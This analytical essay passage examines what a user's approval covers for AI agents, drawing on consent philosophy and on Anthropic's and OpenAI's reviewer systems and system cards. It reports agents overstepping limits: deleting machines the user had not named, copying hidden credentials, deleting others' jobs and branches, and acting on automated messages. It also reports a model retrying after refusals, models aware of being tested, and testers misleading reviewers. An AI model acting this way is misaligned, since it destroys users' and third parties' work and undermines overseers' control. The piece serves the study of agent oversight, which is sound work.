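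A user can also approve in advance that the agent accept third-party "are you sure?" warnings, which makes overwriting more likely. Suppose the shop owner writes, "File my downloads, and click through any warnings." The agent drags orders.csv into Accounts, gets a prompt to replace the existing file, and clicks "Replace". He permitted each step, but together they destroy his telephone orders, and deletion is supposed to need its own confirmation. The agent can avoid this mistake by applying the deletion rule to what the click would do, however the button or the task is worded.

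The rule also makes agents ask unnecessary questions. An agent must confirm before deleting a scratch file it created a minute ago, even though the owner never knew the file existed and would lose nothing.

A rule based on what survives would handle both problems better. The owner could write, "Ask before any step that would leave something of mine without a copy I can restore." That permits renaming the scan and deleting the scratch file, and it covers a move that would overwrite an existing file. He would still need a separate rule about who can see his files. The agent would also have to check more, since it could no longer rely on the command's name. Where it can't check, it can use a command that won't overwrite files, or make a copy first.

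### When undoing a change erases someone else's work

Saving a copy first helps only if the agent can restore it without doing new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent's tool had edited. In some tests, a simulated colleague then edited the same file. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file, and each way gave the same result on all four versions.

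| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if the file hasn't changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits a different paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

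Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, but in eight tests it also destroyed the colleague's work. Measuring success only by comparing the result with the original would have missed this and given the method a perfect score.

The same thing happened when Waghmare and Sufi ran a test in SQLite, a program that keeps a whole database in one file. The agent's tool created a table, and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the colleague's row. When the test first checked for rows added later, it left the table in place.

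In Git, trying to undo the agent's commit removed a colleague's commit from the branch instead. The colleague had committed on top of the agent's work, and the usual undo command steps back by one commit. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so this was less serious than the lost row. Even without a colleague's commit in the way, if the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way.

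A more careful undo worked better. One database tool saved its changes permanently before reporting back, so the ordinary cancel command could not undo them. But the researchers had recorded the old value, and they wrote a reverse change that would run only if the row still contained the agent's value. This restored the old value and preserved a colleague's edits to other rows. If the colleague had edited the same row, the reverse change did nothing.

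The experiments show that an undo can destroy later work, but they don't measure how often this happens. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery and used made-up files on a local machine. The colleague had always finished editing before the undo began, so the tests don't cover two people changing a file at the same time.

An undo is a step with its own act tree. Restoring the saved copy also erases any paragraph a colleague has added since, and the agent can't learn about that paragraph from the copy. Before undoing its own change, the agent should compare the current file with the version it left behind. If they differ and it can't separate its own changes from the later ones, it should show the user the later work and ask which changes to keep.

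## What a given approval covers

Suppose the shop owner's agent stops before filing the new orders.csv and asks, "May I move this file into Accounts?" He says yes, and the move destroys the old orders.csv with its two years of telephone orders. Someone could argue that he approved the loss:

1. The owner approved the agent's moving the new file into Accounts.
2. The agent's moving the new file into Accounts was its overwriting the old file.
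3. So the owner approved the agent's overwriting the old file.

The first premise is true, and the second follows from Anscombe and Davidson's view that the agent performed one act that can be described in several ways. But hardly anyone would accept the conclusion.

### Approving something under a description

The argument replaces one description of an act with another. This works in "The move took half a second", because the overwriting took half a second too, but it can fail after verbs like "want" or "believe". Hamlet wanted to kill the man behind the arras, who was Polonius, but he didn't want to kill Polonius. Philosophers call such contexts referentially opaque.

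O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argued that consent is opaque, meaning that people consent to a proposal as someone has described it to them and don't automatically consent to its implications, consequences or more specific aspects. For example, a patient may agree to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, and so not have consented to receiving bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* likewise describes a man who consents to a physician touching him as part of a cancer examination, but who hasn't consented to the touching under every description.

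The argument looks stronger if permission applies to the event itself. When the owner clicks "Allow", the approval gate releases the whole call. If he permitted that event, he seems to have permitted it however it is described.

But the owner gave his approval before the move happened. Manson (2018), in *The Scope of Consent*, points out that someone who lends a camera permits a type of act, not one particular taking of the camera. The permission covers the borrower collecting it in one tie or another, even though these would be different acts. Similarly, the owner's approval could have led to many different moves, including moves into an Accounts folder with no orders.csv in it.

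A coarse theorist, who counts the move and the overwriting as one act, can therefore accept that the owner approved the move but deny that the owner approved the overwriting. Davidson held that an act can be intentional under one description but not under another, and the theorist can say the same of approval.

A fine-grained theorist can deny the second premise by saying that the move generated a separate act of overwriting and that the owner approved only the move. But the theorist must still allow approval of an act to cover some of the acts it generates. On Goldman's theory, the agent also performed the acts of moving the file at 3:04 pm and changing the folder's listing. If approval never extended to generated acts, the agent would have lacked permission for those too.

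### Which descriptions matter

Manson explains why some unknown details don't matter by distinguishing agreeing to something from permitting it. A patient lets a clinician take her blood with a syringe that, unknown to her, was made in Scotland. She didn't agree to the use of a Scottish syringe, because nobody can agree to something they don't know about. But she did permit the blood draw, which was done with one, so permission can cover more than the person had in mind.

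People can regret a decision without cancelling the permission they gave. For this reason, Manson rejects the idea that the syringe's origin is irrelevant just because she would have made the same decision had she known it. If the price of candles halves the day after the owner approves an order for them, his approval still covered the order, even though he wouldn't have given it had he known the price would fall.

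Manson's own answer relies on the background rules about what people may do to each other. One of these rules forbids puncturing someone's skin without consent, so the patient has to know about the puncture and intend to permit it. She needn't know where the syringe came from, because no rule forbids touching someone with a Scottish object.

The same test applies to the agent's move. The owner's approval covers changing a folder's listing at 3:04 pm, even though he didn't mention it, because nobody needs his permission for that. The agent does need his permission to destroy his records, and approval of the move doesn't include it.

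The test also explains why swapping one description of an action for another is often harmless. If the owner approves archiving "the newsletter from the candle supplier" and that newsletter is message 8841, the agent may archive message 8841, because the number doesn't affect anything he wanted to decide.

Users can add to the background rules. If the patient tells the clinician about a phobia of Scottish things, the clinician must find out where the syringe was made before using it. The lawyer can likewise tell her agent that her unread marks matter. Philosophers disagree about whether her unspoken restriction still limits what she permitted if she could easily have told the agent but didn't.

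### What the user meant and what the agent could tell

*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021), a book with the same title as Manson's chapter, compares three answers to the question of what consent covers. Woodard's review of the book illustrates them with the example of a friend who has permission to stay in her summer home, and asks whether that permission covers bringing his dog.

On the mental account, the permission covers the dog if she intends it to. On the successful-communication account, she must also communicate that intention to him. Dougherty rejects both because people can permit things they didn't have in mind. Suppose she says "Please, bring your dog!" thinking it is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. Her friend may still bring the Labrador, even if she privately meant to exclude Labradors.

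Under Dougherty's alternative, the Due Diligence Principle, an act falls within the scope of someone's consent only if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant her consent to apply to it (quoted in Ichikawa 2022, *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*). This must be true both of the evidence the other person already has and of the evidence he would have after making the enquiries he ought to make. According to Woodard, how much support is sufficient depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

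The accounts differ on whether a careless approval counts as permission. Suppose the agent shows the owner a clear list of 200 messages to delete, ten of them labelled as invoices, and he approves it thinking they are all newsletters. On the mental account, he hasn't permitted the agent to delete the invoices. On Dougherty's, he probably has, unless the agent had reason to suspect that he hadn't read the list. Dougherty's account suits agents better here, because an agent can improve its evidence but can't inspect the owner's intentions.

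Ichikawa objects that Dougherty merges two duties. Suppose you ask a man if you can use his back yard for a gathering, and a passing train drowns out his yes. Ichikawa thinks the man has consented and you have a separate duty to check. On Dougherty's principle, the gathering isn't yet within the scope of the man's consent, because your evidence is too weak.

Suppose the user who asked for a clean-up of old branches had also meant the ones her agent deleted on the shared server. Dougherty would say the deletion was still outside her consent, because her words left the matter open and the agent could have asked. Ichikawa would say she had consented and the agent was reckless. They would classify the incident differently in a log, but both would tell the agent to ask first.

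Woodard's main practical complaint is that the principle is very demanding. Applying it means weighing conventions, context, the person's character and how burdensome it is to check, and the two parties may disagree about all of these. A company building a reviewer has to turn this weighing into instructions a model can follow.

### How auto mode reads authorisation

In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer stands in for the user. According to Anthropic's March 2026 account, read-only tools and edits inside the project's folder run without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allows them.

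The software shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer caught fewer overreaching actions. A reviewer given only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

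The reviewer first checks a step against more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and then against a short list of exceptions. It considers whether the user authorised the step only after both checks. This resembles Manson's account, because the rules specify which descriptions need permission and the user's words show whether she gave it. Under its instructions, the reviewer treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

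In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The instruction covered the user's own job, whatever its name, and the agent's mistake was to guess which job that was. If the job it picked belonged to a colleague, even the user's explicit approval might not have been enough. Manson notes that people can usually permit only what affects their own rights, so a parent can't consent to treatment for someone else's child.

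Anthropic says auto mode would block both this deletion and the deletion of the old branches. But in cases like the cancelled job, hiding tool results from the reviewer prevents it from distinguishing a job name the agent found in a search from one the agent made up.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block the step if in doubt. If it blocks the step, the second stage considers the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

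| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage receives only steps that the first blocked, so more than half of the final misses must be actions that the first stage stopped and the second let through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it took one user's request to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to a force-push, which replaces the history stored on the server. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

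These errors are presumed approvals rather than unrecognised steps, but the sample over-represents presumed approvals. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample would rarely include a loss that nobody noticed, such as a silent overwrite.

### Stating the scope explicitly

If reviewers misjudge consent because they have to infer its limits, stating the limits should help. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a test of this. The researchers gave the reviewers of three coding agents the same recorded steps twice, the second time with a statement of what the user had authorised.

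| Reviewer | Unauthorised steps missed, before | After | Authorised steps blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

There were few unauthorised steps, from 24 for Claude Code to 84 for Codex, and the cases differ from Anthropic's, so the 67 per cent is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent. The improvement is still notable because both kinds of error fell, whereas Anthropic's second stage reduced one and increased the other.

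Other remedies did much less. Using a stronger model from the same company reduced the misses for Claude Code but not for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code improved only because the stronger model refused to answer any second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks a step when it gets no verdict. Showing the reviewers more about the target of a step reduced needless blocks from 25 to 16 per cent but left the overall miss rate at around 60 per cent.

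That last result complicates a change Anthropic made to auto mode. By August, the reviewer could see whether a project had uncommitted edits before allowing a hard reset. Seeing that the reset would also destroy work should help with an unrecognised step, but it doesn't show whether the user agreed to lose that work.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a test built around the same difficulty. Each of its 50 scenarios combines one operation with four authorisations that differ in details such as who may receive a document or how many times the agent may use a signature. A reviewer therefore can't do well on the test by learning which operations are dangerous.

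### Machines the user hadn't named

A precise authorisation helps only if the agent keeps to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers), labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

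On any theory of individuation, approval to delete machine 1 doesn't cover deleting machine 5. Deleting machine 5 isn't deleting machine 1 under another description, and deleting machine 1 doesn't generate it. The model seems to have treated approval to delete three specific machines as permission to delete any three. Failing to find the names was a reason to go back to the user, because it showed that something she believed about the machines was wrong.

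In a second case, a user asked the model to keep a data pipeline running. When a job couldn't read its files, the model searched hidden folders for saved login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had approved the goal, but the model treated that as approval of a method she would have wanted to decide on separately.

Both accounts are summaries by OpenAI's automated monitor, so they may leave out context. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to overeagerness and partly to the model assuming that anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited is allowed. Anthropic's reviewer starts from the opposite assumption. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that users would strongly object to, though OpenAI says these remained rare. OpenAI later reported that, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags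 for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

### Standing permissions

Many approval prompts also offer "always allow" or "don't ask again". Someone who clicks this permits an act-type in advance, without seeing the individual act-tokens. This is acceptable in principle. Manson describes people who give blood samples for any future medical research, not knowing which studies will use them. Their consent is broad, but it doesn't let anyone sell their data or pass it to the police.

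A rule in an agent's settings often has much worse limits, because it identifies the type of action by the opening words of a command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". These users probably clicked "always allow" on one harmless script, but a Python program can delete files, send mail or publish a database, so the rule permits almost anything.

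Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June, and 62 per cent had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

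A standing permission is safer if the shop owner words it in terms of results, such as "You may always archive newsletters from these ten senders." The agent can apply it to newsletters the owner has never seen, but not to invoices. "You may always use the archive command" would also cover invoices, because the agent uses the same command for both.

Reviewers can also mistake a single approval for a standing one. If the owner lets the agent delete one supplier's old newsletters on Monday, that is some evidence of what he would say about deleting another supplier's on Tuesday, but he hasn't yet approved the second deletion.

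### Approvals for one exact step

At the other extreme, software can tie an approval to a single step in a single set of circumstances. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, explains how to do this for programs that run unattended, with the example of publishing a make-up quiz:

1. The agent writes out the exact step without performing it. It lists the course, the quiz, the students, the opening and closing times, and the conditions that must hold, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz. It also includes a hash of the questions, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits them.
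2. A person approves that description. The software records who approved it and gives the approval a fifteen-minute life and a code that works only once.
3. Just before acting, the software checks everything again. If anything has changed, it stops and the agent prepares a new request.

Attaching a condition to an approval directly addresses the substitution argument. The owner could approve moving orders.csv into Accounts on the condition that Accounts contains no file of that name, so the approval would not cover a move that overwrites one. If his partner saves an orders.csv there before the agent acts, the software detects the file and the approval lapses.

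The expiry time addresses Manson's puzzle about a man who asks "May I kiss you?", hears yes, and leaves for twenty years before acting on it. People know from shared understanding that such a yes has lapsed, but software needs an explicit time limit.

An approval should lapse only if something changes that would make the user want to reconsider it. For an approval to delete 200 newsletters, that means a change to the list of messages or to what they contain. If the approval depended on the whole mailbox staying exactly as it was, the next message to arrive would cancel it.

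Even when an approval covers one exact action, the owner may not understand what he is approving. He learns nothing from a hash, and if the request lists only a command and two folder names, he may approve the destruction of his records without realising it.

### What a request for approval must state

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person who gives valid consent has to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. If an agent writes "I'll tidy up Accounts next unless you object", the first condition may not be met, because the owner may take the message as a progress report and not realize he is being asked for consent. His silence wouldn't establish consent, since, as O'Neill observes, people who don't protest may not have noticed. The UT Austin slides tell programmers never to treat an absent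 operator as having given permission.

The third requirement takes more work, and the cases above show what a request needs to include.

| What to state | For the file orders.csv | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The act the user would want to decide on, in plain words | "Replace", not just "move" | A reviewer takes "Clean up the PR" to cover a force-push |
| The exact targets | The orders.csv already in Accounts | The agent deletes branches on the server as well as local ones |
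| What the user would lose or reveal, and any way back | Two years of telephone orders, with no backup found | The owner approves a loss he doesn't know about |
| What the agent is assuming | That no other copy exists | The agent cancels a job with a similar name |
| How far the yes extends | This move only, today | One harmless script leads to permission for all of Python |

The agent might ask, "The Accounts folder already has an orders.csv with two years of telephone orders in it, and I can't find another copy. Moving the new file there would permanently replace the old one. Shall I replace it, or save the new file under a different name?" If the owner answers "Replace it", he has explicitly approved overwriting the old file, so nobody has to infer that from his approval of the move.

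The request leaves out the command, the file sizes and the time. O'Neill warned that patients already get more information and fine print than they have time for, and that adding more won't improve their consent. An agent that listed every true description of a move would make the important one hard to find. The agent should include a detail if it makes the step one the user has reserved for himself, or if he has said he cares about that detail.

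Suppose the owner approves the replacement, and the agent then notices that the old file has a second sheet containing customers' unpaid balances. His approval covered only the loss of the telephone orders that the agent had described to him, so the agent has to ask him about the balances.

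## When to ask, and who should judge

An agent that can write a clear request for approval still has to decide when to make one. It is often unsure whether a step would destroy anything, or whether last week's approval covers today's deletion. If it asks about every doubt, the user will spend too much time answering questions, but if it never asks, it will sometimes destroy things she wanted to keep.

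### Weighing a question against an interruption

An agent that is unsure can compare what a question is likely to save with what it costs. It should ask if

p × q × L > c

where:

- *p* is the chance that the step is an action of the kind the user meant and that she hasn't approved it
- *q* is the chance that the person asked would notice the problem and refuse
- *L* is the loss if the step wrongly goes ahead
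- *c* is the cost of interrupting her, in the same unit as *L*

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the person stops a bad step with probability *q*, so the expected loss from the step falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, but being asked adds a loss of *c* for her. Asking therefore reduces the total expected loss by *p* × *q* × *L* − *c*, and the agent should ask when that is more than zero.

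Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder of old supplier files for the shop owner. It thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the folder also contains order records. The owner has said he is finished with last year's paperwork, but the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he didn't mean the order records, if there are any. So *p* is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Rebuilding the records would take him 500 minutes, and answering a question takes half a minute.

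If he would catch the mistake 13.6 per cent of the time, asking saves 0.01 × 0.136 × 500 = 0.68 minutes on average. That is more than 0.5, so the agent should ask. If he would catch it only 5 per cent of the time, asking saves 0.25 minutes and isn't worth the interruption. The break-even point is *q* = 10 per cent. Both of these low catch rates come from an experiment on people who were approving an agent's commands.

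The agent can often improve the numbers before it asks. Listing the folder takes none of the owner's time. If the list shows no order records, *p* falls to almost zero and the agent can go ahead. If it shows some, only the second doubt remains and *p* rises to 0.2. A question then saves 5 minutes on average, even if the owner would catch the mistake only 5 per cent of the time. The agent can also raise *q* by naming the order records in its question, or reduce *L* by moving the folder to Trash instead of deleting it.

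### Where the rule fails

The rule relies on the agent's own estimate of *p*, which is wrong when the agent fails to recognise what a step would do. An agent that thinks a command only moves a file will set *p* to zero and not ask. Someone else therefore has to set a minimum *p* for risky kinds of command, based on how often agents have misjudged them.

Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophic losses. Suppose a step has a one in ten million chance of destroying a company's only database, which would waste a million minutes of work. Then p × L is 0.1 minutes, and under the rule the agent goes ahead. But nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably. If the true figure is a hundred times higher, asking is worthwhile even at a *q* of 0.136. And if the loss puts the company out of business, the minutes saved on other days can't make up for it. When a step risks a loss like this, the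 agent should always ask, or better, have no access to the database.

A user may also have a right to be asked. If the shop owner says "ask before deleting anything", he has reserved the decision for himself, and the agent must still ask even if he tends to answer carelessly. A patient who signs every form without reading it still has the right to refuse an operation. The calculation applies only to steps where the user's instruction leaves it unclear whether to ask.

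Finally, the loss may fall on someone other than the user. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that reserved classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user lost nothing, so a calculation based only on the user's losses would not have led the assistant to ask for approval. *L* has to include other people's losses. Even then, the user may be the wrong person to ask, because the user has no right to give away another customer's place.

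### Four possible judges

A person, the agent itself, or a separate reviewer model can judge each step. A developer can also decide in advance with a rule or a sandbox.

| Judge | What it can take into account | What it is likely to miss | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting agent | The conversation, its plan and everything it has read | Mistakes in its own understanding of the step | None unless it asks |
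| A fixed rule or sandbox | The command and what it can reach | Circumstances the developer didn't foresee | Writing the rule, and needless stops |
| A separate reviewer | The user's messages and the proposed step | Wishes that nobody wrote down | A short wait, and some wrong refusals |
| A person | Her own wishes and promises | A dangerous step among many routine ones | An interruption each time |

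The rule for asking also applies to a reviewer model, with different values of *q* and *c*. Suppose a review delays the owner by three seconds, or 0.05 minutes, and catches 89 per cent of bad steps. The review is worthwhile whenever p × L is more than about 0.06 minutes. If a person takes half a minute to answer and catches 13.6 per cent of bad steps, asking them is worthwhile only when p × L is more than about 3.7 minutes. So a reviewer model can check many steps that would not justify interrupting a person, provided it seldom blocks good ones.

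### How often people catch a dangerous command

The figures for people come from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers to its coding agent. In auto mode, a reviewer model allows or blocks steps. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

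The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so stopping a command if either objected would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent, barely better than auto mode alone.

The testers were probably more careless than real users, because they were working in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. They also lacked a real user's main advantage over a reviewer, which is knowing what she wants. The commands were dangerous no matter who had asked for the task, so the study shows little about cases where the danger depends on what the user wants. In Anthropic's earlier test on real overreaching actions, auto mode missed 17 per cent, mostly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. Nobody has tested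 how often the users would have caught the actions it missed.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was justifying a change to its own product. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. But people's performance would have to improve enormously in a more realistic setting to close the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent.

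Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Its researchers took sessions from May and June that a safety system had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm each contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. They counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

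### Approval fatigue

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

If fatigue does explain most of it, a needless question takes up the owner's time and also makes later questions less useful. In the supplier files example, where p × L was 5 minutes, a question is worth 0.85 minutes when the owner is fresh and 0.25 minutes after fifty prompts. Once he is worn out, every later question like that one is worth 0.6 minutes less, which is more than the half-minute he spends answering it, so an agent that counts only the half-minute will ask too often.

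Users of Claude Code reject 3 per cent of permission prompts, but 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. Most prompts concern routine commands that should be approved, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Some plans must be rejected for their quality and not their safety. Even so, people clearly engage more with a plan, which describes the work in terms of what they want done, than with a single command.

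Too many questions can also lead people to turn off approvals. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem at OpenAI, where users who tired of approving network requests and small scripts switched to a mode without a sandbox. A user in that mode has less protection than one who is asked fewer questions.

### A sandbox with a reviewer at its edge

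OpenAI's response, released for its coding agent Codex in April 2026, combines a fixed boundary with a separate reviewer. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands inside a sandbox. It needs approval for anything beyond that, such as using the network. In the Auto-review setting, a second agent decides whether to approve, instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

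OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a useful safety test, so the researchers invented cases. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of the invented actions in which an agent overreached by sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It approved 99.1 per cent of the real requests that users had approved, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because some of those users had probably approved without reading.

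The boundary depends on where a step reaches, not on what it would do, so a harmful step inside the boundary can go unreviewed. If the shop owner's Accounts folder is inside the area Codex may edit, the agent can move the new orders.csv over the old one without review. The reviewer's 90.3 per cent doesn't apply here because the reviewer never sees the step. A version history for that folder, or a move command that does not overwrite existing files, would protect the owner better than a more capable reviewer.

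According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the setting, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see most tool results. OpenAI's is therefore more likely to spot a name the agent made up, but also more exposed to text that could mislead it.

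A refusal comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent can choose a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. This amounts to refusing the type of action and not just the particular call, since otherwise the agent could reword the command and try again. The software interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

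The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then considers her decision, but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. Testers found ways to mislead it, and an agent deliberately hiding its purpose could write a request that looked harmless.

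### Agents that judge their own steps

Before these reviewers existed, OpenAI relied mainly on training an agent to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that an agent with a web browser and a terminal asked before 91.0 per cent of the steps that called for confirmation, about the same as two earlier agents (90.8 and 92.1 per cent). OpenAI considered this figure an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. Among the most critical steps, the agent asked before 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages and 100 per cent of financial transactions and changes to permissions.

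This measure, called confirmation recall, has two weaknesses. An agent could score 100 per cent by asking before everything, since needless questions don't count against it. And the testers have to decide in advance which steps call for confirmation, so the score can't reveal a type of step they overlooked.

More recent tests count bad outcomes instead. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), testers ran models in simulated office software, including email, messaging and sales tools. They made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. They ran the models with and without a written confirmation policy, which specifies when the model must stop and get approval.

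| Share of runs with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

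These failure rates are for whole tasks, so they aren't comparable with the 91.0 per cent from 2025. They also describe models from September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers two newer ones.

A policy on when to ask cut the older model's bad outcomes by more than half but made little difference to Astra, which already did well without it. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it may have already learned much of what the policy requires. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, possibly because a rule about disclosure doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed it is disclosing anything, though the card doesn't break the leaks down by cause.

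Neither model was perfect even with the policy, and both may behave better in tests than in ordinary work. In a separate simulation of coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent that asks for approval must also wait for an answer and accept a refusal. OpenAI tested whether agents accept refusals by starting each task just after Auto-review had refused a step. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar, while Astra did not try to in any run.

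Astra did worse at waiting for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute placed it in simulated cybersecurity exercises where some targets were off limits. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent), but it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27 per cent). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A test of confirmation recall might have given Astra credit for asking, but an approval gate in the software would have held the step until a real answer arrived.

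### The case for human judgement

If people catch so little and reviewers catch so much, it may seem best to leave people out. Wang and colleagues, who traced the loss of the Replit database to the agent's excessive access, disagree. They give five reasons why people have to take part in decisions about an agent's security:

1. Users' instructions are imprecise, so a model that checks steps against them is using an unreliable standard.
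2. Some doubts depend on facts about the user that appear nowhere in the instructions. No model can supply those facts, however capable it is.
3. The text that misleads an agent can also mislead the model reviewing it.
4. A user's direct statement is more reliable than a model's inference. Software can easily enforce "only read files in this folder", but a reviewer may struggle to decide whether some other file is relevant to the task.
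5. Companies that sell agents have chosen to involve people. Of 21 systems that the researchers surveyed in April 2026, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let users write rules. None, by their count, relied on a model to check each step against the user's intent.

The last reason is the weakest. A company may ask for approval because the feature is easy to build or shifts the blame to the user, so the feature's popularity doesn't show that it works. The count is also out of date. Anthropic had described auto mode a month before the survey's cut-off, and auto mode's reviewer checks whether the user authorised a step, which is close to the check that the survey found nobody making. By August, auto mode was the default for most of Claude Code's subscribers. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most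 of its other apps too, though its published tests cover only coding.

The second reason is much stronger, and it still applies as models improve. A reviewer that doesn't know what the lawyer's unread marks mean to her can't protect them, even if it reasons perfectly. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents that could ask for missing details did up to 74 per cent better than those that couldn't.

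But this is a reason to get information from the lawyer, which she can provide without approving every step. If she writes "Don't mark my messages as read" once, a rule or a reviewer can apply it consistently to ten thousand messages. The fourth reason supports the same conclusion, because its example of a direct statement is a rule rather than an answer to a prompt.

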